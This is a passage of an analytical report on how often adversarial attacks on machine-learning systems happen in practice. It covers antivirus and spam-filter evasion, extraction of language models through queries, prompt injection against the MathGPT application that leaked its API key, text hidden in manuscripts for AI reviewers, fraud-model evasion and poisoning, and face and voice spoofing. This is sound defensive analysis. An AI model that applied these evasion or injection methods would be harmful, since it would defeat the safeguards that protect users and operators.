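| Cylance antivirus | Text associated with trusted programs made malware look harmless | A practical attack, which outsiders disclosed to the company |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers copied the filter's model and prepared a transfer attack on the copy | Disclosed to the company; other parts of the filter still worked |
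| Face-recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | An ordinary security lapse that could have made white-box attacks possible |
| Machine translation | Researchers copied a service for one pair of languages | Building a translation system would be easier than copying the whole service |
| Patterned paper on a hat | The wearer avoided recognition by a face-recognition model | The paper is conspicuous and could draw attention to the wearer |
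| Voice check | A sound played during speech let the wrong speaker pass | It appears to need a known room and a fixed distance to the microphone |
| Chinese tax office | Criminals passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | A real theft that stronger identity checks could have made much harder |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results in 2011 | Neither side needed machine learning, and Google lost little |

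Of the eight cases, only the tax fraud clearly involved criminals stealing money, and nothing in Raff and colleagues' account suggests that the thieves computed the face-recognition model's gradients. The search dispute was between two large companies, and Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described. The other six cases are research, disclosures by outsiders, or a leak that nobody is known to have exploited.

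The way Raff and colleagues selected cases affects this result. They took most of them from a catalogue of attacks on AI, leaving out any that people had carried out by hand, and added published attacks that claimed to be practical. The review therefore can't show how common simple attacks are, and eight cases are too few to estimate how often any kind of attack occurs. It does show that several examples people cite as proof of a present danger come from experiments.

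Cylance is the strongest case for making models more robust. Antivirus companies sell their products to home users, so anyone can buy a copy, take it apart and test files against it in private. Raff and colleagues found few alternatives to a more robust model for antivirus products. They think robustness matters most when attackers can extract the model from a product they own, or when thieves have already stolen the data behind it. In both situations, the attacker has far more access than a bank's customer does.

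### Incidents and exercises in MITRE's catalogue

Raff and colleagues used ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems maintained by MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation. It contains both crimes and demonstrations, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often attacks happen. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue now labels a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an authorised test or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if it has appeared in a real incident.

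The ATLAS catalogue held 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, reports 57 in 2026. MITRE (2026) says more than 20 new case studies came from a project that also extended the catalogue to language models and to agents, which are AI systems that take actions with little supervision. So some of the growth reflects MITRE's own work on the catalogue rather than a rise in crime.

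Entries 8 to 17, which are among the older ones, illustrate the mixture. Researchers or authorised testers carried out six of these ten attacks, including all five that used a computer to search for effective changes to an input. Outsiders did real harm in three, and in the remaining one a user probed a public application.

One of the six is the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter. Proofpoint had left the filter's scores in email headers, although Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that a security-critical system would show its scores to outsiders. The attackers, who were researchers, sent many messages through the filter and collected the scores. In another case, researchers attacked Kaspersky's malware detector, which converts files into features on the user's computer and sends the features to a model on the company's servers. They worked out the features from the software on the computer,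 trained a substitute model on the detector's answers and used gradients to alter malware. The detector classified most of the altered files as clean.

In a third exercise, the testers broke into a company's network by ordinary means, using a valid account, and copied the model file and the training data. This access, which most outsiders lack, let them use gradients to prepare adversarial examples on their own computers. They then used the examples successfully on the live service.

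The three harmful cases needed no such calculation:

- In 2016, Twitter users turned Microsoft's chatbot Tay against its owner by feeding it racist messages. Tay learned from its conversations and had a "repeat after me" function, so it soon produced similar messages for other people.
- Someone uploaded a malicious software package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Computers that installed it sent private files to the attacker.
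- A man in California made false driving licences with stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs. An identity check matched his selfies to the licences, and some of his claims for unemployment benefit went forward.

The PyTorch attacker didn't try to make a model err. Tay's users poisoned its training data by talking to it. The Californian gave the face-matching model two pictures of the same man, so the model was arguably right even though the system as a whole was wrong.

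### Intrusion detectors

Computer networks are a good place to look for skilled attackers, since people who break into them already understand software. Many organisations run intrusion detectors, which watch traffic and warn administrators of possible attacks. As elShehaby and Matrawy note, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade these detectors outside research.

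elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, explain why. They reviewed research published since 2022 and drew up an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attacker must achieve before he succeeds. He has to know, or guess, which features the detector computes. He has to alter his traffic so that those features change in the right direction. The traffic must still reach its target and do its damage. And he normally has to manage without seeing the detector's output, which goes only to the administrators.

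The features also limit what the attacker can change. Some are on/off values that are already on, so he can't raise them. Some describe the target's replies, which he doesn't control. Others depend on each other, so he can't make a connection last longer while shortening the gaps between messages in both directions. If he enters a false length in a message's header, the receiving computer may discard the message. An attacker with enough control of the network to read the detector's output could try changes until one worked, and would have little need for gradients.

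The review found three more practical routes, each with a drawback. An attacker can add random padding without any feedback, but this sometimes makes his traffic easier to detect. He can infer the detector's reactions from side effects such as response times, but these also vary with network load, and long observation increases his risk of discovery. Or he can train a substitute model on traffic he has intercepted, but the study that did this assumed he had half of the target's training data.

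elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether regular retraining would make an attacker's knowledge out of date. They trained three kinds of detector on recorded traffic and attacked each with full knowledge of its parameters. All three lost much of their accuracy. After the detectors had trained on one more day's traffic, attacks based on the previous day's gradients left accuracy above 90%, and the result was similar after two days.

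That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, but the attack was not designed to survive retraining. In the experiments on Gmail's file-type detector, retraining also stopped most transfer attacks at first, until the researchers looked for changes that fooled many substitute models at once. The intrusion study covered three days of a 2018 dataset and detectors that its authors had built. They accept that the three practical routes could still do serious damage. Their conclusion that evasion "remains impractical" is a judgement about obstacles in one field, and it applies less well to malware detectors that anybody can buy.

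### Why skilled attacks may go unseen

An adversarial example does not reliably show how it was made. A blurred logo may come from an image editor or from a program that tried a thousand degrees of blur and kept the most effective. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that none of their 100 phishing pages came from a gradient attack, and say they would have to ask the attacker to be certain. When they wrote, forensic methods for telling manual changes from computed ones were only beginning to appear.

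They argue that a phisher who can succeed with a blurred logo has no reason to use anything more elaborate. This is persuasive about attackers who need only a modest success rate across many pages, but less so about an attacker with a single valuable target and months to prepare, such as an intelligence service, which would also take the most care to leave no evidence.

Successful evasion is harder to count than failed evasion. A bank learns of many fraudulent payments its model missed because cardholders complain, but nobody complains when a banned visitor walks past a camera unrecognised. An operator that discovers an evasion may also keep quiet, since publicity could embarrass it and help other attackers. The lack of recorded gradient attacks is therefore better evidence of their absence in fields where victims notice their losses.

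These objections leave open how many hidden attacks there are, but they do not provide a confirmed case. The claim that criminals mostly don't use gradients has more support than the claim that they already use them widely.

### When the work becomes cheaper

The economic argument depends on the price of skilled labour, which AI systems may be lowering. In a public discussion in 2022, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no obvious common feature for defenders to recognise, rather than finding an adversarial example. Building such a tool is ordinary software engineering, and an AI system that writes code could do some of it.

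In the earlier example, a card thief could raise his profit by 50 euros per card by spending 5,000 euros on a substitute model. If the bank changed its rules after every 40 cards, he would gain 40 × 50 = 2,000 euros and so lose 3,000. If an AI system reduced the cost of the work to 500 euros, he would make 1,500, even with no change to the bank's model.

Cheaper labour doesn't remove the other obstacles. The thief still controls only about ten features, sees no scores and loses cards when the bank refuses them. Simple attacks become cheaper too, because the same AI system can produce a thousand phishing pages with slightly different logos. Criminals will switch to gradient-based attacks only if the extra success is worth more than the extra cost. Raff and colleagues expect this to happen eventually, arguing that attacking the model will become the easiest option left as companies improve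 their ordinary security.

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the methods hackers use against computer systems in general. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and several techniques that rely on AI. Such a breach is different from evading a trained model, and the entry does not measure how much labour the AI saved. Still, the breach makes it harder to assume that a complicated attack needs a large team of specialists.

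### Copying language models

Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model through queries is usually worthwhile. The thief spends time and money on a copy that is at best as good as the original and falls behind whenever the owner improves the original. In the translation case, researchers copied the service's translation between one pair of languages, but the service offered more than 100 languages. Copying all of it would require about 5,000 such attacks, each with its own collection of sentences. Raff and colleagues also point out that independent developers reproduced much of the ability of an early GPT language model and released the result for free within about a year.

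In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported campaigns to extract the abilities of their language models. Some attackers evidently considered the effort worthwhile, perhaps because a developer can use answers from another company's model to train one it already has. Copying then becomes one step in building a product rather than an alternative to building one. The developer can also ask only about subjects in which its own model is weak.

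The saving could be large. If a specialist charges 50 euros to write a worked solution and a query costs 5 cents, 100,000 solutions cost 5 million euros from specialists and 5,000 euros from the model. The copier may well remain behind the original, as Raff and colleagues predict, but a slightly weaker model that costs far less can still be profitable. Their argument is stronger for a model that does one narrow task, especially if the owner limits queries.

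The three companies are interested parties, since they sell access to the models and compete with firms that might copy them. They also have to decide which accounts are being used to copy a model's abilities and which belong to unusually heavy customers. Even so, these campaigns fit the pattern in the older evidence. The copier needs accounts and many queries, but doesn't need to compute the model's gradients.

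### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Prompt injection requires even less preparation, because the attacker writes instructions in ordinary language. In one case in MITRE's catalogue, a user tried this on MathGPT, a public application that answered mathematical questions by having the language model GPT-3 write a short program and then running it. He suspected the application would run whatever GPT-3 wrote, so he typed instructions to ignore the mathematics and do something else.

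One attacker of an application built on GPT-3 began with a harmless test, which worked. He then obtained the secret key that billed GPT-3 use to the application's owner, and could have used it to run up charges. Another instruction produced a program that never finished, and the application stopped responding until its server restarted. He had no access to GPT-3's parameters and learned what he needed by using the application as any visitor could.

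Much of the damage came from how the owner had set up the system around the model. If the owner had run the programs in a closed environment, without the key and with a time limit, the same instructions would have achieved little.

The MathGPT user typed his instructions himself. People with ordinary motives have also tried indirect prompt injection. Some authors, for example, hid text in scientific manuscripts for AI reviewers to read. They need no account on the reviewer's system and may never learn whether the text had any effect.

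## Fraud detection, where every customer can submit inputs

Anyone with a card number can attempt a payment, so a bank can't prevent strangers from submitting inputs to its fraud model, but it can limit how much of the input a payer controls, how often they can try and what they learn from each attempt.

### One payment from checkout to chargeback

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy headphones for 240 euros from an online shop. The card number, the amount and details of the thief's device go to the bank that issued the card, and the bank's software turns them into features. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) separates raw features, such as the amount, from aggregated features, which the software computes from the history of the card or of the shop's payment terminal. The amount divided by the card's average payment is an aggregated feature.

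The bank compares the model's score for the payment with a threshold. Real thresholds are usually far below the 0.5 of the earlier examples. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) explains that genuine payments so outnumber frauds in the training data that the model gives nearly everything a low score. Suppose the bank approves payments that score below 0.05, refuses those above 0.6 and asks the cardholder to confirm the rest. The payment for the headphones scores 0.2 and no rule overrides the score, so the bank sends a request to the cardholder's phone.

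This step-up check is a form of strong customer authentication, which EU law requires for many electronic payments. The payer has to prove his identity in two independent ways, such as with a registered phone and a fingerprint. The thief has neither, so his payment is blocked. But banks in the European Economic Area applied the check to only 40% of electronic card payments in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. One reason is that contactless payments in shops are often exempt.

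If the headphone purchase had scored 0.04, the bank would have approved it without an investigator's review. The bank would have learned of the fraud when the cardholder read his statement, perhaps weeks later, and disputed the payment. It could then have reversed the payment and reclaimed the money from the shop, a process known as a chargeback. It would also have relabeled the payment as fraud.

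### What the payer controls and what he learns

| Part of the payment | Can the thief choose it? | Does he know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount, shop, hour, delivery address | Yes | Yes |
| Device and internet connection | Mostly | Yes |
| Card brand and issuing country | Only by using another card | Yes |
| The cardholder's past payments | No | Rarely |
| Other people's payments at the same shop | No | No |
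| Score, threshold and rules | No | No |

The thief's choices affect features that he can't see. A payment of 240 euros is eight times the average for a cardholder who usually spends 30 euros, but below average for one who usually spends 300. Without knowing the cardholder's average, he can't tell whether a smaller amount would make the payment look more ordinary. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters didn't seem to adapt their first payment with a stolen card to the cardholder's habits.

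A thief who tries a stolen card learns only whether the payment was approved or declined, and a decline may only mean that the account is empty or that the owner has cancelled the card. If he then switches cards, the new card has a different transaction history, so he can't be sure that his adjustment to the payment caused the next result.

### Card testing

In card testing, a criminal makes small payments with a long list of stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work. Each payment is a query to the fraud system. The EBA and ECB suggest that this mass testing may help explain why criminals seldom need to deceive cardholders in remote card fraud. Stolen numbers are plentiful. UK Finance, the British banking industry's association, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that its intelligence unit returned 2.77 million compromised card numbers to card issuers in 2025.

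Suppose a criminal buys 10,000 untested card numbers at 50 cents each and one in ten works. He pays 5,000 euros for 1,000 working cards, or 5 euros per card, compared with the 20 euros a thief paid in the earlier example. He may recover the whole cost by selling the working cards, so the queries could end up costing him nothing. A script that tries one number per second finishes the list in under three hours.

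If shops limit each device to five card numbers a day, trying the same list takes 2,000 device-days. That is 100 days with 20 devices, and many owners will have cancelled their cards by then. The criminal can fake new devices or spread the attempts over many shops, so the limit works best when somebody can count attempts across all the shops.

A criminal who tests cards learns more about the cards than about the model. A successful 1-euro donation doesn't show him how the model would score a 240-euro purchase of headphones. To learn that, he has to try to buy the headphones, a constraint central to Lunghi and colleagues' threat model. Each of his experiments is therefore a fraud attempt, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can experiment before attacking.

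### Late and wrong labels

A fraud model needs regular retraining because criminals change their methods, but the newest payments have the least reliable labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recent payments of a certain kind were fraudulent, a rate of 5%, and the bank blocks any kind of payment with a fraud rate above 3%. If cardholders have disputed only 20 of the 50 when the bank retrains the model, the other 30 still count as genuine. The model learns a rate of 2% and lets such payments through.

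A criminal could produce the same error on purpose. If he made another 1,000 honest purchases of the same kind through accounts he controls, the training data would contain 50 frauds in 2,000 payments, or 2.5%. At 250 euros each, the purchases would total 250,000 euros. If he also owned the shop, he would get most of this back and might lose only a 2% payment fee, or 5,000 euros. This is poisoning under the label limit described earlier. The criminal can't choose the labels, but the attack works with the purchases correctly labelled "genuine".

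The calculation describes a hypothetical attack, which would cost much more against a large bank. If the original group held 100,000 payments instead of 1,000, the attacker would have to make 100,000 purchases and pay 500,000 euros in fees.

Labels can also be wrong without anyone intending to damage the model. A customer may falsely dispute his own purchase to get his money back, and the bank may then record the purchase as fraud and train on it. Refused payments often have no reliable label, since the bank can't observe whether the cardholder would have disputed them. The training data may therefore contain little evidence that the model is wrongly refusing honest customers.

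The bank can wait for disputes before it trains on a payment. But if it waits three months, the model is always three months behind, unless investigators label some recent cases sooner. Retraining can also stop a thief from exploiting a pattern he has discovered, though Lunghi and colleagues warn that he may profit from it before the update.

### Research attacks and the access they assume

Two earlier studies of attacks on BankSealer, a system for detecting fraud in online banking, assumed that the criminal had put malware on the victim's device and could read past payments. Criminals do use such malware, but infecting a device takes far more work than buying a card number. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the attack would be hard to repeat on a large scale.

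Cartella and colleagues at Sony assumed instead that the attacker had the training data. Their main experiment used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and set the threshold at 0.192. On test data the model caught 91% of the applications it should have rejected, 82 in all, but most of the applications it flagged were good.

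They then altered the 82 applications with three standard attacks. All failed at first, because the attack software stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5. Once the researchers gave it the correct threshold, every attack succeeded. The success rate stayed at 100% when they allowed only possible values and barred changes to four fields, including age and credit history. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

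They also used a substitute model to prepare 44 fraudulent transactions, which they sent to a fraud detection system in daily use. The system gave 35 of them a lower score than the originals and accepted six, or 13.6%, without human review. The team kept the details of the system confidential. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 27%. A thief without training data would presumably do worse, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues found that few outsiders have such data.

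The two teams disagree about whether an attacker needs to fool human reviewers. Cartella and colleagues steered their changes away from fields that a reviewer would probably check, which in one attack reduced the changes to those fields from 592 to 214. Lunghi and colleagues consider this unnecessary, since investigators see only the few most suspicious payments. They are probably right about card payments, because a payment with a low enough score never reaches a reviewer, but their argument doesn't apply to a lender that reads every large application.

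FRAUD-RLA assumes the least access of these attacks. The thief has a supply of cards, controls some features of each payment and sees only whether the payment goes through. A program chooses the values of those features by reinforcement learning. It starts with random combinations, gets a reward of 1 for each approved payment and 0 for each refusal, and gradually shifts towards combinations that earned rewards.

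Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated card payments against a neural network and a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. A fixed rule also refused any payment with an extreme value. They compared the attack with simple imitation, in which the thief copies the statistics of a sample of genuine payments. The table gives the share of frauds that succeeded.

| Model and hidden features | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation |
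|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, nothing hidden | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, card and terminal history hidden | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, nothing hidden | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, card and terminal history hidden | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The rows with hidden history are closest to a real card thief's position. The two models missed 18% and 19% of ordinary frauds, so a bank that compared them only on past fraud would see no reason to prefer either. Under attack, however, the random forest remained hard to fool, while the neural network was nearly useless. Presumably the forest relied more on the history, which the thief couldn't change.

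In this threat model, a refused transaction also blocks the card. The thief would lose 228 cards in his first 300 attempts against the random forest, and thousands more attempts would barely improve his success rate. He would lose about 60 against the neural network.

Real attackers can have this access, but the experiment made the attack easier in other ways. Half of the payments in the data were fraudulent, and the attacker got each answer immediately and could make unlimited attempts. Lunghi and colleagues say that the program is not ready to use against a real system, partly because it can't handle features that are categories rather than numbers.

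The most recent of these studies varied the attacker's freedom directly. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked neural networks trained on several financial datasets, including loans from the American lender Lending Club and a set of online payments. A loan record has to be consistent, because the monthly instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

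instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332 dollars. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 dollars without changing the instalment, the figures no longer match, and the lender's software can reject the record before the model scores it.

The researchers ran the attack in three ways and counted the valid records whose classification changed, averaged over three runs.

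| Restrictions during the attack | Loans | Online payments |
|---|---|---|
| None, with invalid records discarded afterwards | 3.7 | 0 |
| The attack repairs the record after each step | 2,071 | 93.7 |
| The same, changing only fields open to the attacker | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

Both models look safe in the first row only because the attack was not designed to produce valid records. The two models differ greatly in the last row, which is the realistic case. Borrowers supply much of the information the loan model relies on, such as income and the purpose of the loan. The payment model relies more on facts that the institution holds, so restricting the attacker to the fields he could fill in himself eliminated nearly all successful attacks on it.

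These counts include changes in both directions, so they don't measure successful fraud alone. An honest applicant whose altered record makes the model classify them as a bad risk is also counted. The attacker also had the model's parameters, which almost no borrower has. But the attacker could change a numerical field by only a tenth of its standard deviation, whereas a real thief can easily halve the amount of a purchase.

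Adversarial training helped most where the attacker had the most control. Zeng and colleagues measured PR-AUC, which shows how well a model ranks bad records above good ones and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The realistic attack cut the loan model's PR-AUC from 0.308 to 0.105, below the 0.2 expected from a random ranking. An adversarially trained version scored 0.316 under the same attack. For online payments, the attack cut PR-AUC only from 0.433 to 0.412, and adversarial training raised it to 0.453.

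Their results also show that the advantage Lunghi and colleagues found for decision trees does not always hold. Under an attack that used only the model's scores and ignored whether the inputs were valid, XGBoost did better than the neural network on loans (0.179 against 0.121) but worse on online payments (0.037 against 0.109).

### Official fraud rates

The attack rate is the fraction of a system's inputs that come from attackers. No authority publishes this rate for card payments, but official fraud rates give a rough lower bound.

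| Card payments | By number | By value |
|---|---|---|
| EEA, 2024 | 0.015% | 0.033% |
| EEA, 2024, remote | 0.068% | 0.091% |
| EEA, 2024, in person | 0.003% | 0.007% |
| Euro area, first half of 2025 | 0.016% | |
| Euro area, second half of 2025 | about 0.015% | |
| France, first half of 2025 | | 0.048% |
| Greece, 2025 | | 0.019% |

The EEA figures come from the EBA and ECB, which counted 17 million fraudulent payments among 111 billion, or about one in 6,500. The fraud rate by value is roughly twice as high because the average fraudulent payment was 76 euros, while the average payment was 36.

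The 0.016% is a central bank figure reported in Cyprus Mail's *Fraudsters target high-value credit transfers in Cyprus as losses double* (2026). For the following half-year, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports about nine million fraudulent transactions in the euro area, 79% of them by card. That is about 7.1 million fraudulent card payments, or about 0.015% of the 47.8 billion card payments in the ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026). The French rate comes from the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *La fraude aux moyens de paiement au 1er semestre 2025* (2026), and the Greek one from the Bank of Greece, as reported in Zougla's *Στα 22,6 εκατ. ευρώ οι απάτες με κάρτες το 2025*.

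The true attack rate is higher, mainly because these statistics leave out failed attempts. UK Finance counts a case only if somebody lost money, and it estimates that British banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. If the same share of fraudulent card payments failed in the EEA, the attack rate there would be 0.015% / 0.3 = 0.05%, or one payment in 2,000. This adjustment is rough because the British estimate measures the value of fraud, not the number of payments, and covers more than cards. Cardholders also overlook some small frauds, which lowers the official figures, while false disputes raise them.

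Averages also hide sudden attacks. If a small shop normally handles 200 payments a day and a card tester sends it 5,000 more in one day, 96% of that day's inputs come from the attacker.

### Robust models or stricter controls

One argument for making fraud models more robust is that payments move quickly and a model decides on most of them without human help, so a thief who finds a pattern that works can repeat it until someone notices. FRAUD-RLA's results against the neural network show how bad this could become, even when the thief sees only approvals and refusals.

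Other controls can help because such a thief needs many attempts, and a bank can restrict them. Limits per card and device slow him down, a delay before delivery gives the bank or the cardholder time to object, and an identity check can stop him whatever score his payment received. The EBA and ECB report that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher for payments to recipients outside the EEA, where strong authentication may not apply, than for domestic payments. Authentication can't explain the whole difference, because foreign payments differ in other ways. For bank transfers, authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate, probably because banks check the riskiest transfers most often.

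Criminals get around these controls too. The European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, finds that they increasingly combine deception, malware and the misuse of genuine authentication, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*. In digital-wallet provisioning fraud, one of the methods it lists, a criminal adds a victim's card to his own phone, for instance by tricking the victim into revealing a code. Payments from that phone can then look properly authenticated.

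Identity checks are weakest when a criminal tricks the customer into making the payment, because the customer passes every check. The EBA and ECB report that in 2024 criminals tricked the payer in 71% of fraudulent credit transfers, up from 55% the year before, but in only about 2% to 3% of card frauds. A delay can still help the victim, but instant transfers remove that delay. Over three years, the number of instant transfers in the EU countries with complete data rose by 98%, and the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. The value of the fraud, however, grew more slowly than the value of the transfers.

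For stolen cards, the evidence favours investing first in limits and identity checks, since they hinder both simple guesswork and computed attacks. Adversarial training and independent income checks are more useful for loans, because an applicant can plan for weeks and the lender's model depends on what he writes. Lunghi and colleagues are working on training models to rely mainly on features that an attacker can't control or see, which could help in either case.

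## Face and voice authentication, where one success is enough

Attacking a face check can be profitable even if many attempts fail, because a criminal who passes once in another person's name can obtain a bank account or a legally valid digital signature and keep using it until somebody notices. A stolen card number is usually good for only a few purchases before somebody cancels it.

### How a face becomes a score

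A face check compares two pictures, such as a passport photo and a selfie. A neural network called a matcher turns each picture into an embedding, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Its developer trains it so that pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Software then computes a similarity score, often with this formula:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

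Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The system accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold. Voice checks compare recordings of speech in the same way.

Suppose for simplicity that each embedding has only two numbers and the similarity threshold is 0.7. The passport photo gives (0.6, 0.8) and its owner's selfie gives (0.8, 0.6), so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the system accepts the owner. A criminal's face gives (0.96, −0.28). Its similarity to the passport photo is 0.35, so the system rejects him.

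A false acceptance is letting in the wrong person, and a false rejection is turning away the right one. Raising the score required for a match reduces false acceptances but causes more false rejections, because bad light or a ten-year-old passport photo can lower an honest customer's score. Developers usually measure the false acceptance rate on pictures of strangers who are not trying to look like anyone else, so a bank can't use a rate of 1 in 10,000 to estimate how often an attacker will succeed.

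A blend of two faces can match both people even when they look little alike. If two embeddings have similarity s, the point midway between them has a similarity of √((1 + s) / 2) to each. For the criminal and the passport photo, s is 0.35, so a perfect blend would score 0.82 against both faces and pass. The formula is only a rough guide, because real networks do not place a blended picture exactly midway.

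### Passing as someone and avoiding recognition

Opening an account in another person's name is impersonation, a targeted attack in which the attacker has to raise his similarity to that person's face. A banned visitor who wants to get past a camera only has to lower his similarity to his own stored picture. This untargeted attack is usually easier, as with the image attacks described earlier.

The risk of a false match also depends on how many comparisons the system makes. One-to-one verification checks whether a selfie matches one document or account, while a search compares a face with everyone in a database. With a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 people in the database, a stranger has about a 63% chance of matching at least one of them, if the comparisons are independent. Operators of large databases therefore need a stricter threshold, but this helps the banned visitor,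 because he doesn't have to lower his score as far to avoid a match.

A bank can also catch impersonators by searching earlier applicants' selfies for the face in each new one. It may find the same face under many names, although blending weakens the resemblance.

### Repeated tries and lockouts

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

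| Chance per try | 5 tries | 38 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 32% | 63% |
| 4% | 18% | 79% | 98% |

As with the spam messages described earlier, real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose that one mask in 25 always fools a system and the other 24 never do. The average success rate is 4%. An attacker who shows one randomly chosen mask five times still has only a 4% chance of success, but one who shows five different masks has a 20% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

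A lockout limits the number of tries. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that certifies sign-in methods. The revision history of its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) records a limit of five attempts, dating from a 2017 draft. Five tries are far too few for the decision-only attacks on image models described earlier, which needed hundreds of queries. An attacker would have to prepare the picture elsewhere, for instance with a transfer attack.

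Lockouts work less well against an attacker who can impersonate many people. If each try has a 4% chance of success, five tries against each of six people give the attacker a 71% chance of at least one success. When the attacker applies for a new account, there is no account to lock, so the operator has to count tries by device, document or internet connection. Lockouts may also let anyone shut out the real account holder by failing five times on purpose.

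Session checks look for signs of fraud outside the face. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider lists several, including software that imitates a phone, a virtual camera driver, and a location that doesn't fit the identity document. An app can usually check more of these than a web page can. Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, also recommends low limits on new accounts and a further check before the first large transfer. These measures reduce what a criminal gains from a false face, though they don't make it easier to detect.

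### Three attacks on three parts of the system

A deepfake is a face or voice made or altered by AI, and a criminal can deliver it in more than one way. People often use the word for every attack on a face check, so the table separates the attacks by the part of the system they defeat.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Part he defeats | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pattern | Computes a pattern that changes the similarity score, then wears it or adds it to a picture | The matcher | No dedicated test among those below |
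| Presentation attack | Shows a photo, mask or screen to a real camera, or plays a false voice to a real microphone | The check for a live person | ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
| Camera-feed injection | Replaces the camera's signal with other video | The connection between the camera and the identity check | CEN/TS 18099 |

The attacks can overlap. A criminal who injects a deepfake still needs the matcher to accept the face, and someone wearing glasses with a computed pattern still has to pass the check for a live person. But a defence against one attack may do nothing against another. For example, even perfect detection of masks at the camera doesn't help if software replaces the video after it leaves the camera.

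### Patterns computed against the matcher

The best-known experiment with a wearable pattern is *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues. They had the parameters of face-recognition networks and used gradients to choose the colours of a pair of eyeglass frames. They optimised each pattern over several photographs of the wearer, so that it would still work if the pose changed slightly, and used only colours a printer could reproduce. Then they printed the patterns and attached them to real frames.

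Three of the researchers wore the glasses. They avoided recognition in at least 97% of the pictures, but their success rate at impersonating others ranged from 16% to 100%, depending on the wearer and the target. In one test, a man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of the pictures.

The attack in the experiment was easier than fooling a bank's face check. The researchers had white-box access, photographed themselves indoors, and did not have to pass a check for a live person. Their networks also classified each face as one of 10 or 143 known people, whereas a bank's system tests whether a selfie is similar enough to the photo on one document.

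The attack in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) needed much less access. Many voice checks use two models, one that compares the speaker with the customer and one that detects artificial speech. The attack starts with a computer-made copy of the customer's voice and removes traces that distinguish it from human speech. Up to 99% of attacks succeeded within six tries against the weaker systems tested. A single four-second attack on Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate rose above 40% in less than 30 seconds of speech.

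Those results show that allowing only a few attempts gives little protection when each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. Five independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give an attacker a 41% chance of at least one success. The results are for systems as they were in 2023, and their makers may have changed them since.

### False faces at the camera and in the feed

A presentation attack requires a physical object or a screen, and the camera may reveal it through flat skin, reflections or the edge of a mask. An injection attack avoids these problems by inserting false data into the system. At a FIDO conference in October 2026, Chris Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium described three places where an attacker can do this: the camera feed, the app or device, and the connection between the app and the remote service (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake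 threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026).

Allgrove describes six methods. Four supply a false or modified camera: a virtual camera in software, one in hardware, a video capture card, and a program that imitates a whole phone. In the other two, the attacker lets the real camera record and then swaps the data, either by changing a function inside the app or by intercepting the connection. Allgrove finds that imitation phones mostly fail against systems that look for injection. He also says that vendors disagree about which parts of this path they are responsible for, so a bank that buys a face check may leave one of the three places unprotected.

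Stephanie Schuckers, a professor who works on biometric testing, presented a defence in which the user's screen shows a series of random shapes. The camera records their reflections in the user's eyes, and the system checks that they appear in the right order. If the screen shows one of four shapes five times, a video recorded in advance has a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of containing the right series. A deepfake program would not have to guess if it could copy the reflections in real time.

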